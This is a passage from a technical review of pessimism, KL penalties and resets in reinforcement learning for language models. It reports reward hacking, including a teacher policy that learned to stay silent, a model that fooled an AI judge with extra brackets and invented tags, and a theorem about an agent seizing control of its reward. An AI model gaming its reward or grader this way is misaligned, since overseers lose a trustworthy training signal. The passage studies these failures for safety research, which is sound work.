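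Xiao and colleagues also prove that no rule comes close to the best possible performance on every problem. Suppose two actions have 100 trials each, their rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and one action is better by 0.3. A neutral rule picks the wrong action 1.7% of the time. A rule that picks action A unless action B leads by more than 0.2 is wrong only 0.02% of the time if A is better, but 24% of the time if B is. As the number of trials grows, the gap, measured as a ratio, between a rule and the best rule for a given problem can become arbitrarily large. They conclude that "any reasonable algorithm is equally optimal, or not optimal," depending on the problem it faces.

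### When each rule wins

In their clearest illustration, 10 good actions are worth 0.8 each and 90 bad ones are worth 0.2 each. The log has thousands of trials of some actions and one trial of each of the others.

| Actions with thousands of trials | Pessimistic rule earns | Optimistic rule earns |
|---|---|---|
| The 10 good ones | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| The 90 bad ones | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Pessimism does better if the well-tried actions include at least one good one, and optimism does better if they are exactly the bad ones. Xiao and colleagues point out that the condition for optimism is much stricter. The log must cover every bad action, because otherwise optimism may pick one that was left out.

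They use this to argue for pessimism when there are many actions. Suppose k actions all have different values, and the log covers m of them, chosen at random. Pessimism then has the better regret bound unless the log covers exactly the m worst actions. With two actions and one covered, the log covers the worse action half the time, so neither rule has an advantage. With ten actions and five covered, there are 252 possible sets, and pessimism has the better bound in at least 251 of them. The proof compares upper bounds on regret, not regret itself, but in simulations the share of problems on which the pessimistic rule did best also approached 100% as the number of actions grew.

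The argument assumes that whether the log covers an action is unrelated to how good the action is. A reference policy trained on competent human work covers good actions more often than chance would, which strengthens the case for pessimism. The assumption fails in the other direction on unsolved problems, where every logged attempt is a failure and a pessimistic agent that relies on the log will choose another approach that fails.

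Optimism is still a poor remedy for this, because most untried actions would also fail. Suppose there are 1,000 bad actions and 10 good ones, and the log covers 900 of the bad ones. An optimistic agent chooses more or less at random among the remaining 110, so it finds a good one only about 9% of the time. It could do better if it were able to judge the untried actions before choosing, or to try several of them.

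Ni and colleagues found a similar pattern when they allowed new trials after deployment. Their method without an explicit penalty did best on low-quality logs, where good actions are scarce, and on medium-quality logs with moderate coverage. In their two-action example, it did slightly worse than a heavily penalized learner when the unknown action was the worse one, because it used a few trials testing that action.

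### A measure of success that favors pessimism

Xiao and colleagues change how they score the rules to explain why pessimism might still deserve its popularity. They divide the regret on each problem by how hard it is to estimate the best action's value from the log, even for someone who already knows which action is best. By this measure, pessimism is within a small factor of optimal on every problem, while the neutral and optimistic rules can be arbitrarily worse.

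The four-response log shows the effect of the weighting. Suppose first that both rare responses are worthless. The careful response is then the best one. If rewards have a standard deviation of 1, its 98 trials give an estimate with an error of about 1/√98, or 0.1. A maximizer that picks a rare response loses 0.7, which is seven times the difficulty. Now suppose that the novel good response is worth 1.0. With one trial, the error in its estimated value is about 1, so the pessimist's loss of 0.3 is 0.3 times the difficulty.

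The weighted measure therefore gives little weight to a missed discovery when there was little data about it. That is reasonable if the designer wants to judge the learner only on what it could have learned from the log, but it is a poor measure for someone who wants discoveries, because it discounts the losses that person cares about most. Xiao and colleagues claim only that the measure characterizes pessimism, which helps when the log contains enough information to predict the best action's value.

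Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025), in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, suggest comparing each rule with the policy that produced the log. This is a natural test when that policy is already in use and its replacement must not be worse. Leaving out logarithmic factors, they show that a pessimist making one choice can fall short of the logging policy by at most

( √n₁ + √n₂ + … ) / n

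where n₁, n₂ and so on are the trials of each action and n is their total. In the four-response log, this is (30 + 9.9 + 1 + 1)/1,000, or about 0.04. An optimist's shortfall can be as large as 1/√n for the action with the fewest trials, which is 1 here. By this test pessimism is clearly safer, but the test gives no credit for discovering something better than the logging policy.

Sentenac and colleagues also explain why some earlier work judged pessimism more favorably than Xiao and colleagues did. That work fixed in advance how well the log covers the best action, and found pessimism to be optimal over a wide range of coverage. Xiao and colleagues allowed any action to be the best one. Both sets of theorems are correct, and the disagreement is about what the designer may assume.

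In Sentenac and colleagues' analysis, an optimistic learner does better by both measures once new trials far outnumber the logged ones, because it corrects its bad choices and keeps its good ones. They propose a learner that starts out pessimistic and tries uncertain actions only when it can absorb the possible loss. As with Ni and colleagues' method, this works only if the rewards from the new trials are correct.

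### Probabilities and stakes

A designer willing to assign probabilities to the possibilities may not need a pessimistic rule. *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (2023) calls the usual reliance on lower confidence bounds "inherently flawed" when the goal is low regret under the designer's own beliefs, and proposes minimizing a bound on that regret directly.

In the example, suppose the designer thinks the two rare responses are equally likely to be the good one. Each then has an expected value of 0.5, so a system that maximizes expected true reward chooses the careful response. The designer's doubts about high scores are enough to make the system cautious, without any extra penalty. If the designer becomes 80% confident that a particular rare response is the good one, its expected value rises to 0.8 and the system should choose it. A rule that considers only the worst case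 would still reject it.

How much confidence the designer needs depends on the stakes. Suppose a rare response is worth B if it is good and costs L if it is an exploit, and the alternative is still worth 0.7. Trying it raises expected reward if the probability that it is good exceeds

(0.7 + L) / (B + L)

| Value if good (B) | Cost if an exploit (L) | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70% |
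| 1 | 10 | 97% |
| 10 | 0 | 7% |
| 100 | 10 | 10% |

Strong pessimism is sensible in the second row, where an exploit does far more damage than a discovery does good. It would be a mistake in the third, where the system can discard a failed attempt without harm. Buckman and colleagues argued for pessimism from probability instead, by assuming that most policies are bad. Both are good reasons for restraint, but neither follows from the scores and counts in a log.

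The designers could estimate the probability from checked examples. If reviewers examined 50 earlier responses that were rare and highly scored, and found 40 of them good, the designers would have some basis for an estimate of 80%. That estimate would apply only to responses produced in a similar way. The model may produce exploits more often as training continues, and the designers would then have to check again. They have to judge the stakes themselves, based on what the system is for and what its mistakes could damage.

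## Is familiar-looking behavior safe?

KL penalties, quantilizers and the chi-squared penalty don't require judging whether a new response is good. They assume that a policy close to a trusted reference will seldom do anything terrible, because the reference seldom does. This works well if the reference is the actual behavior of trusted people, but the reference is usually a model that learned to predict them. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that staying close to a good predictor guarantees much less than staying close to the people themselves.

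### Distance from people and distance from their imitation

Suppose trusted people never press a certain button, and a model trained on their behavior assigns a 1% probability to pressing it. The model is a good imitation, since the divergence of the people from the model is only ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01. A policy that also presses the button 1% of the time has zero divergence from the model, but its divergence from the people is infinite because it sometimes does what they never do. So a KL penalty can keep a policy close to a well-trained model without keeping it close to the people the model imitates.

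More careful modeling would not remove the problem, because a good predictor should assign some probability to actions it has never seen, especially in new situations. Someone who has watched a colleague handle invoices for a year still can't be sure what she would do in a flood. This uncertainty does little harm if a system only samples from the predictor, since it will rarely take the unfamiliar actions. But an optimizer can take one of them often if that action earns more reward.

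### Little restraint in new situations

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove this for an ideal imitator. The agent's life is one sequence of actions and observations, and trusted people choose the first k actions. The imitator considers every computable hypothesis about how the people choose. A hypothesis that takes ℓ bits to write as a program gets a prior probability of 2^(−ℓ), so simpler hypotheses start out more probable. The imitator then updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. This method is called Solomonoff induction.

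Let ξ be the imitator's predictions and U the utility that the agent maximizes, on a scale from 0 to 1. U plays the part of the proxy reward. K(·) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. Suppose an event E happens for the first time. For any value v below the best achievable, some policy π then earns more than v and satisfies

D(π ‖ ξ) ≤ Δ bits, where Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ(history)) + d

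The divergence covers all the agent's remaining actions, whatever it observes. The units used so far are nats, and one bit is ln 2, or about 0.69, nats. The constant d is small and is the same for every utility and event. The third program length is included because π searches for a plan worth more than v and needs v to know when to stop. Since v can be any value below the maximum, choosing a slightly lower value may make v simple. The paper states a limit about twice as large, but its proof establishes this one.

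The proof goes as follows:

1. Take any program that the imitator considers as a hypothesis about the people.
2. Write a twin that copies this program until E happens and follows π afterward. The twin needs at most Δ extra bits, so its prior probability is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
3. Before E, the twin and the original make the same predictions, so no data can favor one over the other.
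4. When E happens, the twins together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total probability. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that π gives it, which limits the divergence to Δ bits.

For example, suppose Δ is 100 bits. The twins may then have only about 8 × 10⁻³¹ of the probability, and nobody sampling from the imitator would ever see their behavior. Yet an agent can follow π for the rest of its life with a total penalty of 69 nats, which is less than 0.0007 nats per action over 100,000 actions. Multiplied by the commonly used β of 0.001, the total penalty is 0.07, so the agent would accept it for a gain of 0.1 in utility.

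Nearly all of the penalty comes at the start. Once the agent has taken a few actions that only the twins predicted, a Bayesian imitator assigns high probability to one of the twins being right, and therefore to more actions of the same kind. The agent can also copy the imitator without penalty until E happens and save its whole penalty allowance for afterward.

The theorem establishes only that π exists, but an optimizer that finds the best policy within a budget of Δ bits must score at least as well as π. Whether this is bad depends on the utility. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues consider an agent that could get the maximum reward permanently by seizing control of how people reward it, where no harmless behavior earns as much. If an honest breakthrough earned the most, π would make that breakthrough, and the same proof would apply. Unlike the heavy-tail result of Kwa and colleagues, this one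 doesn't require extreme rewards, since U never exceeds 1.

Cohen and colleagues still prefer KL divergence to the alternatives they considered. An action impossible under the reference stays impossible under any policy with a finite KL divergence from the reference. They prove that limiting total variation instead makes only utility-maximizing actions more likely, even when the reference is the trusted people themselves.

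### Why more training data barely helps

The number of trusted actions, k, does not appear in the limit. More data makes the imitator more accurate in familiar situations, but it cannot distinguish a hypothesis from one that is identical until something new happens. It can only make simple events familiar, so that the next unprecedented one takes longer to describe.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, reaching a certain time step counts as an event, and round numbers are easy to describe. The ten-billionth step is still ahead after a billion steps, as is the ten-trillionth after a trillion. The exponents in 10¹⁰ and 10¹³ each take four bits to write, so a thousand times as much data has made the next such event no harder to describe.

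Cohen et al. compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite being trained on enormous datasets. The comparison supports the claim that new situations keep arising, but it is less clear that real driving models leave open the possibility of a simple, reward-maximizing policy in those situations, as the ideal imitator does.

### A teacher that stops talking

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues trained a policy on top of Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. The policy wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation. The unmodified model wrote the student's lines and also served as the reference. A separate program scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the policy received that score as reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

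The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per token. At some settings, the penalty no longer constrained the policy once it found a high-scoring strategy, and at stronger settings the policy learned nothing. They then built a policy that could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. They consider this approach more robust than industry practice. They kept three runs each at budgets of 10 and 20 nats, and discarded a fourth run at 10 nats because it had learned too little.

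With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and empty lines are so short that many fit into one conversation. The policy used most of its budget on the first few silences. After that, the reference assigned high probability to more silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget. The policy also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it used almost all of its budget on the same strategy but couldn't make every reply empty.

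GPT-3.5-turbo, judging pairs of conversations, rated the unmodified model's teacher better than the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time and better than the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time. Doubling the length of the conversation at the same total budget halved the divergence per token but did not make the teacher more normal. Silences were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20. The researchers therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the divergence per token.

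The experiment supports part of the theory: an optimizer amplified a simple behavior that the reference rarely produced, for a small one-time penalty. The researchers acknowledge that it did not test the theory's claim that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple because they maximize reward. The amplified behavior was silence, which is simple for other reasons. The change also occurred without an unprecedented event to trigger it, whereas the theorem is about what happens after such an event.

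It is also unclear how far the policy moved from real people. With a budget of 10 nats, a policy can always do something that the reference does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen et al. find it implausible that real teachers would be silent even that often in response to lines such as "I didn't want to bother you." They are probably right about teachers, but Mixtral learned from many kinds of text, which may include a fair number of blank or broken transcripts. The model may have predicted its training data accurately, in which case the mistake was trusting the data.

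### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed repair changes the reference and keeps the KL penalty. It uses an imitator from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, which works much like Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent with a mentor, but is cautious about what a person would do instead of what the world is like. At each step, it does the following:

1. It lists its most probable models of the person. A model makes the list if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the more probable models.
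2. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any listed model gives.
3. If these lowest values add up to less than 1, it uses the remaining probability to ask the person to act.

Suppose two equally probable models agree about the common responses in the four-response example and disagree about the rare ones:

| Response | Model A | Model B | Bayesian average | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
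| Ordinary | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Careful | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0.098 |
| Novel good | 0.002 | 0 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Exploit | 0 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 0.002 |

The reference policy used so far is the Bayesian average, and an optimizer can amplify either rare response from it. If the reference instead uses the lowest values, any policy that ever gives a rare response has infinite divergence from it. But if the person gives the novel good response even once when asked, this rules out model B. The reference then allows that response and still forbids the exploit, because the person's answer supplied new information that distinguishes the two. If trusted people would never give the novel good response, it stays forbidden too.

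This learning can be slow. The imitator asks on 0.2% of prompts, and if model A is correct, the person gives the novel good response on 0.2% of those. The first such response would appear after about 250,000 prompts on average.

If the correct model of the person is on the list, the lowest probability that any listed model gives an action never exceeds the person's real probability of taking it. A KL budget measured from these lowest probabilities is therefore at least as strict as one measured from the person. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the correct model stays on the list forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior probability.

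They also prove that requests for help become rarer over time, in the sense that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum. In a toy example, the imitator chose restaurants for a travel agency's three clients, who would leave if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. It started with about half a million models of the human agent and made roughly 12,300 recommendations per run. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left. The theorem's guarantee about requests is much weaker than this result, since its upper limit on the sum of the cubes for this example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰.

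Nobody knows how to build such an imitator for a language model. The guarantee holds only if the set of models includes the correct one and α is well below that model's prior probability, which the designers would have to guess. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues suggest that several separately trained models might approximate the set. But where a catastrophe is possible, these researchers are reluctant to rely on this approach without a strong argument that the models cover every relevant possibility.

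### Does conservative training make later hacking worse?

Developers sometimes train a model conservatively on existing data and then continue with live optimization against a reward model. In the workshop paper *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that the conservative first stage makes the second less safe.

They trained Qwen3-14B, an open language model, with direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a policy to pairs of better and worse responses. The setting β controls how closely the policy stays to its reference, and they used values of 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379. They then optimized each version against a proxy reward, the average score of three smaller reward models, on GSM8K's school math problems, and measured true performance as the share of correct answers. Their damage score adds up, over the course of training, how far the proxy reward exceeds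 accuracy, each relative to its starting level. The score was 31.1 for the least conservative version, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the most conservative.

They propose that conservative training concentrates the policy on a narrow range of responses, and that the reward models were trained on few responses like these, so their scores disagree. The optimizer would then exploit the disagreement, and a policy with little variety would have few other ways to improve.

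The paper's measurements fit this poorly. Variety, measured as entropy, was almost the same in all three versions (0.81 to 0.82). The most conservative version's responses were closer to the reward models' training data than the least conservative version's. Disagreement among the reward models did rise with β, from 1.80 to 2.09. The paper also states that entropy cannot rise as β increases, but the result derived in its appendix is that entropy cannot fall.

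The damage score is hard to interpret. It ignores negative gaps between proxy reward and accuracy, but the gap was negative for most of training. In the least conservative version it fell as low as −3 million, probably because the formula divides by a starting reward that can be close to zero. The live stage also penalized each version's departures from its own starting point in proportion to β, so the versions differed in both stages of training.

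Even without these problems, three conditions would provide little evidence. If β had no effect, the three scores would still come out in this order one time in six. Sahoo and colleagues fit a curve with three adjustable parameters to the three points, and they acknowledge that the perfect fit is no evidence for the curve's shape. Their results justify testing whether conservative early training protects a model later, but are too weak a basis for expecting it to do harm.

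### References that are too sure of themselves

In new situations, the ideal imitator leaves too many possibilities open, but real neural networks often leave too few. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) studied simulated robots whose reference policies imitated a few expert demonstrations. Such a policy predicts a mean action, μ₀, and a variance, σ₀², which represents its uncertainty. The variance should grow in situations unlike the demonstrations, but in the networks they examined it shrank toward zero, so the policy was most confident in unfamiliar situations.

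For two normal distributions, the KL divergence includes the term

(μ − μ₀)² / (2σ₀²)

where μ is the learning policy's mean action. Suppose the two means differ by 0.5. With a variance of 0.01, the term is 12.5, and with a variance of 0.001 it is 125. An overconfident reference therefore punishes the learner severely for disagreeing with it, even where its own advice is bad. The updates to the learner also grow in proportion to 1/σ₀², which can make training unstable.

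Rudner and colleagues confirmed this by taking a reference whose average actions earned 60% of the best possible performance and changing only its variance. At smaller variances, the penalty and the updates grew very large, and learning slowed or failed. In another test, where a simulated hand had to open a door, the reference's average actions succeeded about 80% of the time. With variances from standard neural-network methods, the learner succeeded at most 20% of the time and eventually got worse, even though a minimum value kept those variances from reaching zero. With variances from a Gaussian process, a statistical method whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data, the learner succeeded almost every time.

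This repair would worsen the problem that Cohen, Bengio and colleagues describe. A reference that is very uncertain in unfamiliar situations hardly penalizes anything there, so the reward determines what the policy does. That helped in the door task because the reward was correct. The learner earned it only when the door opened. If the reward had a flaw that the robot could exploit only in unfamiliar positions, a well-calibrated reference would let the robot exploit it, while an overconfident one might prevent this by accident. An imitator that asks for help avoids the choice between these two kinds of reference, but someone has to be there to answer.

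### Errors in both directions

A reference can also slow the learning of improvements that are already in the data. Yuan, Yu and colleagues point out in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* that DPO measures progress relative to the reference. Suppose the reference makes the worse of two responses ten times as likely as the better one. A policy that makes it only five times as likely has improved on the reference, so DPO's correction weakens even though the worse response is still more likely.

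In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of KL penalty in reinforcement learning on coding tasks. A strong penalty on the policy suppressed reward hacking but also held back learning, leaving accuracy within three points of the original model's. The other penalty preserved a chosen persona, the way the model behaves under a particular prompt. It cut reward hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2% and kept the gains in accuracy. A penalty can therefore be too broad because of the behavior it preserves, as well as because of its strength.

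Defenders of KL penalties can reply that the theorem is about an ideal imitator and an optimizer far better than any existing one, and that it does not apply to a budget smaller than Δ. Strong penalties also work in ordinary training. *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (2025) reports that two standard methods avoided reward hacking on summarization and helpfulness tasks when the researchers tuned them to do so, which required strong KL penalties. But developers do not always want to use strong penalties. In 2024, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues wrote that all leading language models used a KL penalty, but *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that some recent training recipes omit it when fixed rules determine the reward.

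A LessWrong post, *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, makes a broader case for small policy changes. Suppose a robot has learned through training to carry a grandmother out of a burning building by the front door. If each update changes its behavior only slightly, the robot is unlikely to start blowing up buildings to get people out faster, even if it expects a high reward for doing so, unless something similar has worked before. The author adds that this reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, and that it would be better to limit changes in outcomes than changes in actions.

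One commenter replies that KL penalties mostly keep individual sentences natural and do little to restrain long-term plans, so a model can reason its way to blatant reward hacking in fluent prose. This is a serious objection for systems that act over many steps, but it doesn't quite fit the silent teacher, whose first silences were unusual even as individual lines. Another LessWrong post discusses the paper by Cohen, Bengio and colleagues and shares its title, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. A reader of that post suggests checking whether behavior looks normal at several scales, from single tokens to a summary of the whole. A summary of the teacher's behavior would have looked very strange.

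Readers of that post also disagree about whether familiarity is the right requirement. One argues that a system that can extrapolate reward to a new situation can probably extrapolate normal behavior too, but adds that normal behavior is not necessarily safe. Another replies that reward extrapolates further, because people can recognize that someone has cured malaria even if they would not have taken any of the same steps themselves.

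The defenders are most convincing about disasters that trusted people would never cause and that would take many unusual actions. A tight budget for the whole task makes these much less likely, even if the reference is imperfect. But a cure for malaria might take just as many unusual actions, and the same budget would rule it out. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues accept a version of this limitation. They describe their own fix as a route to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" and say they have no plan for reaching the best performance possible.

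## What does restraint cost in capability?

Developers who have dropped KL penalties have mostly done so for tasks where a program can check the answer. An unfamiliar answer that passes such a check is usually right, so a penalty for unfamiliarity prevents few mistakes. The penalty may also hold back learning, because the best policy can be far from the starting model. For example, a model that has learned to test its own work and try several approaches writes very different text from one that answers at once.

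### A penalty that stopped progress

The best evidence for dropping the reference comes from He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*. They trained open language models on math and programming problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a KL penalty of strength β = 0.001, using the original model as the reference. They then continued training this model with a higher limit on answer length, once with the same penalty and once with none.

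With the penalty, the policy's divergence from the original model fell quickly toward zero. As it did, the policy's scores on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American math contest for high school students, largely stopped improving. He, Liu and colleagues concluded that the penalty was limiting the model's improvement and set its weight, β, to zero for every model they released. The average score on two years of the AIME and a set of programming problems rose from 43.6% to 57.5% for their 7-billion-parameter model and from 57.8% to 72.8% for their 32-billion-parameter model.

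Dropping the penalty was one part of the training recipe that produced those gains. The experiment compared a single penalty strength with zero, on one model, and the contest has only 30 questions.

In theory, such a small penalty should barely reduce capability. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) derives the policy that reaches a given share of correct answers with the least divergence from the reference. That policy multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so their relative probabilities stay the same. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, the nearest policy that always solves it has a divergence of ln(1,000), or 6.9. At β = 0.001, the penalty is 0.007, while the gain in reward is nearly 1.

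Real training does not find this nearest policy. It changes the length, wording and format of answers along with their correctness, and the penalty adds up over every token. In tests by Wu and colleagues, the released 7-billion-parameter Skywork model wrote about 10,000 tokens per math answer. If a policy diverged from its reference by 0.05 per token over those tokens, its total divergence would be 500 and its penalty 0.5, half the reward for a correct answer. In practice, much of the penalty may therefore come from changes that have little to do with whether the answer is right.

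### Moving the reference

In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) kept the penalty and changed the reference instead. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 136,000 problems in math, programming, science, logic and instruction following, with β set to 0.0001, a tenth of Skywork's value. In their tests, this small penalty slowed the loss of variety in the model's answers and made long training more stable.

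They also found that the penalty could come to dominate the training objective, leaving little room for further change. They therefore periodically reset the reference to a recent copy of the policy and restarted the optimizer, the part of the training software that turns measured errors into updates. When they extended their first run without a reset, scores on competitive programming problems dropped sharply. After a reset, with the same settings, validation scores continued to improve.

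Over eight successive runs, the model gained 14.7% in math, 13.9% in programming, 25.1% in science, 18.1% in instruction following and 54.8% on logic puzzles, according to the paper's summary. (Its results section puts the gain in math at 15.7%.)

Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA suggest that arguments against the penalty apply mostly to raw models, which have not yet learned to reason step by step. This does not explain the disagreement with Skywork, whose 7-billion-parameter model started from a capable reasoning model in the same DeepSeek family. The difference in penalty strength and NVIDIA's resets are more likely explanations. Both teams found that a fixed reference eventually hinders training, but the Skywork team did not test resets, and the NVIDIA team did not report final scores for a model trained without a penalty. It is also unclear how much of the NVIDIA model's recovery after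 a reset came from the new reference rather than the restarted optimizer.

As with GARDO's updated reference, a series of resets would only have the effect of a weaker penalty if each round of training reached its exact optimum. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues tested this equivalence in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using a learned reward model as the proxy and a separate 8-billion-parameter "gold" model as the true reward. For a 1-billion-parameter model, resets achieved a higher gold score than any fixed penalty strength they tried.

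They also measured how often the gold model rated each model's summaries above the reference summaries. With resets, this win rate rose from 54.1% to 70.2% for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, from 62.2% to 78.1% for one with 1 billion, and from 68.5% to 76.4% for one with 2.8 billion. A 1.5-billion-parameter model did not improve, scoring 82.5% with a fixed reference and 82.0% with resets.

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to training that continues late in each round, after the proxy reward has leveled off. During this period, the policy settles in what they call flat regions, where small changes to its parameters barely affect the reward. In one of their runs, the reward model's errors on the policy's own answers fell as the policy reached flatter regions, so the next round began with a more accurate reward. A weaker penalty alone does not produce this effect. The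 explanation fits their measurements, but resets also need many more training steps, which may have contributed to the gains.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) gives a second reason for resets. It argues that with a fixed reference, a strong penalty limits how much the policy can improve, while a penalty weak enough to allow large improvements is too weak to stop the policy from losing good answers the original model could produce. The paper proves that if the optimization in each round between resets is accurate enough, the policy keeps the original model's coverage of those answers and approaches the best possible reward.

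That guarantee concerns whatever reward the training uses. Approaching the best possible reward is what the designer wants if the checker is correct, but with the proxy in the four-response example, a policy could approach the highest reward by always giving the exploit.

The benefit of resets is also hard to separate from that of the penalty. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) reports a substantial drop in performance when the researchers removed both, but does not report results for removing only one.

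### Solutions that disappear without a penalty

If KL penalties were the main obstacle to new solutions, a model trained without one should solve many problems that its starting model could not. To look for such problems, Wu and colleagues gave original and trained models the same questions, drew thousands of answers to each, and recorded whether at least one was correct. For the 7-billion-parameter models, they drew 8,192 answers to each math question and 2,048 to each of the others.

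| Questions with at least one correct answer | Skywork, 7 billion parameters, no penalty | NVIDIA, 1.5 billion parameters, penalty and resets |
|---|---|---|
| From both the original and the trained model | 2,685 | 2,400 |
| Only from the original model | 86 | 163 |
| Only from the trained model | 26 | 36 |
| From neither | 607 | 805 |

The Skywork model was trained without a KL penalty, yet there were more than three times as many questions it could no longer solve as questions it could newly solve. It solved 4% of the 633 questions that its starting model never solved, and these made up only about 1% of all the questions it could solve. Dropping the penalty may have helped the model answer more reliably, but it added little to what the starting model could already solve with many attempts.

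The two columns cannot show whether a penalty causes more losses, because the models differ in size, training data and method. Wu and colleagues say that finding the causes would require experiments that change one component at a time.

In their theory, when the reward is simply right or wrong, the exact KL solution raises the probability of every correct answer, so it cannot reduce the chance of finding at least one in any number of attempts. The losses must therefore come from something this solution leaves out.

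One likely cause is that the model learns only from answers it produces. Both teams sampled 16 answers per problem for much of their training. A correct answer with a probability of one in a thousand, like the novel good response in the four-response example, appears in only 1.6% of such batches. The other batches don't directly reinforce it, and it can become less likely as training favors more common answers. This would happen even with a perfect checker and no penalty.

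A comparison by Wu and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained two copies of the same model on the same problems, one to imitate worked solutions and the other with DAPO, a reinforcement-learning recipe whose developers argue for removing the KL penalty. On Minerva, a test of quantitative reasoning, the DAPO model solved 40.8% of questions with a single attempt, and the imitator solved 36.0%. With 256 attempts per question, the DAPO model solved 55.2%, fewer than the imitator (66.9%) or the original model (63.2%). The worked solutions could show the imitator methods that it would rarely have sampled itself.

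Reinforcement learning did help with some problems the model could rarely solve before. On one set of graph-coloring puzzles, NVIDIA's model initially solved none on the first attempt and 90% within 4,096 attempts. After training, it solved 88% on the first attempt. For a user who can make only a few attempts, this is a large gain in capability, even though the model could already find most of the solutions before training.

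A penalty can therefore slow this gain in reliability without being why training finds few new solutions. A designer who wants new solutions may get more of them by showing the model solutions it would not have found on its own, or by rewarding variety, than by removing the penalty (setting β to zero).

### The same penalty with a reliable and an unreliable reward

The experiments described so far on dropping the penalty had fairly reliable rewards. Ackermann and colleagues show how much this matters by training models on the same school math problems with two different rewards. In one version, a fixed rule checked the final answer and its format. In the other, a small language model that knew the correct answer graded each response from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of test problems that the models actually solved:

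| Training method | Rule, 0.5 billion parameters | Rule, 1.5 billion | AI judge, 0.5 billion | AI judge, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No restraint | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

With the fixed rule, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by about eight percentage points and made little difference to the larger model's. With the AI judge, training without the penalty reduced the share of problems the larger model solved from 37.5% to 1.9%, while training with it raised the share to 55.5%. The researchers saw the smaller model fool the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags.

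A designer cannot know how a penalty will affect capability without knowing how good the reward is. With the AI judge, the penalty increased capability, because without it the model learned to fool the judge. Pessimism about unfamiliar answers can help for the same reason, as caution did on school math.

The last row of the table is the alternative that Ackermann and colleagues propose. Gradient regularization favors flat regions directly, without measuring the distance from a reference. Training maximizes

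J(π) − γ · ‖∇J(π)‖²

where J is now the average proxy reward alone, ∇J is its gradient, which measures how sharply the reward changes with the model's parameters, and γ is the strength of the penalty. A policy can move as far from the original model as it likes, provided that it ends up where its reward does not depend on a delicate setting of the parameters.

The method gave the highest accuracy in every column. It also did best on general instruction following, with a learned preference model as the reward. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way beat the reference answers 59.2% of the time, compared with 52.8% for a KL penalty, 49.2% for resets and 44.2% for no restraint. The method kept its advantage with less accurate reward models, but resets did slightly better with the most accurate one.

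These results show that at least part of the capability loss from a KL penalty is avoidable, but not that flatness separates good discoveries from exploits. The method's theory assumes that similar answers have similar true value. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that this may fail in reasoning tasks, where one wrong step can make an answer worthless. A novel proof could be a narrow success of this kind. They also warn that a reward can be wrong in flat regions, where their method might encourage reward hacking. An exploit that works in almost any form, such as the silent teacher's empty replies, could lie in such a region. Gradient regularization uses only the proxy reward and the model, so the impossibility result of Moya and colleagues applies to it as well.

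In tasks with no reliable check, unrestrained training can reduce the capability it is meant to improve. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained language models for clinical counseling and creative writing. When they used only a reward model, its score kept rising, but performance on outside tests eventually fell.

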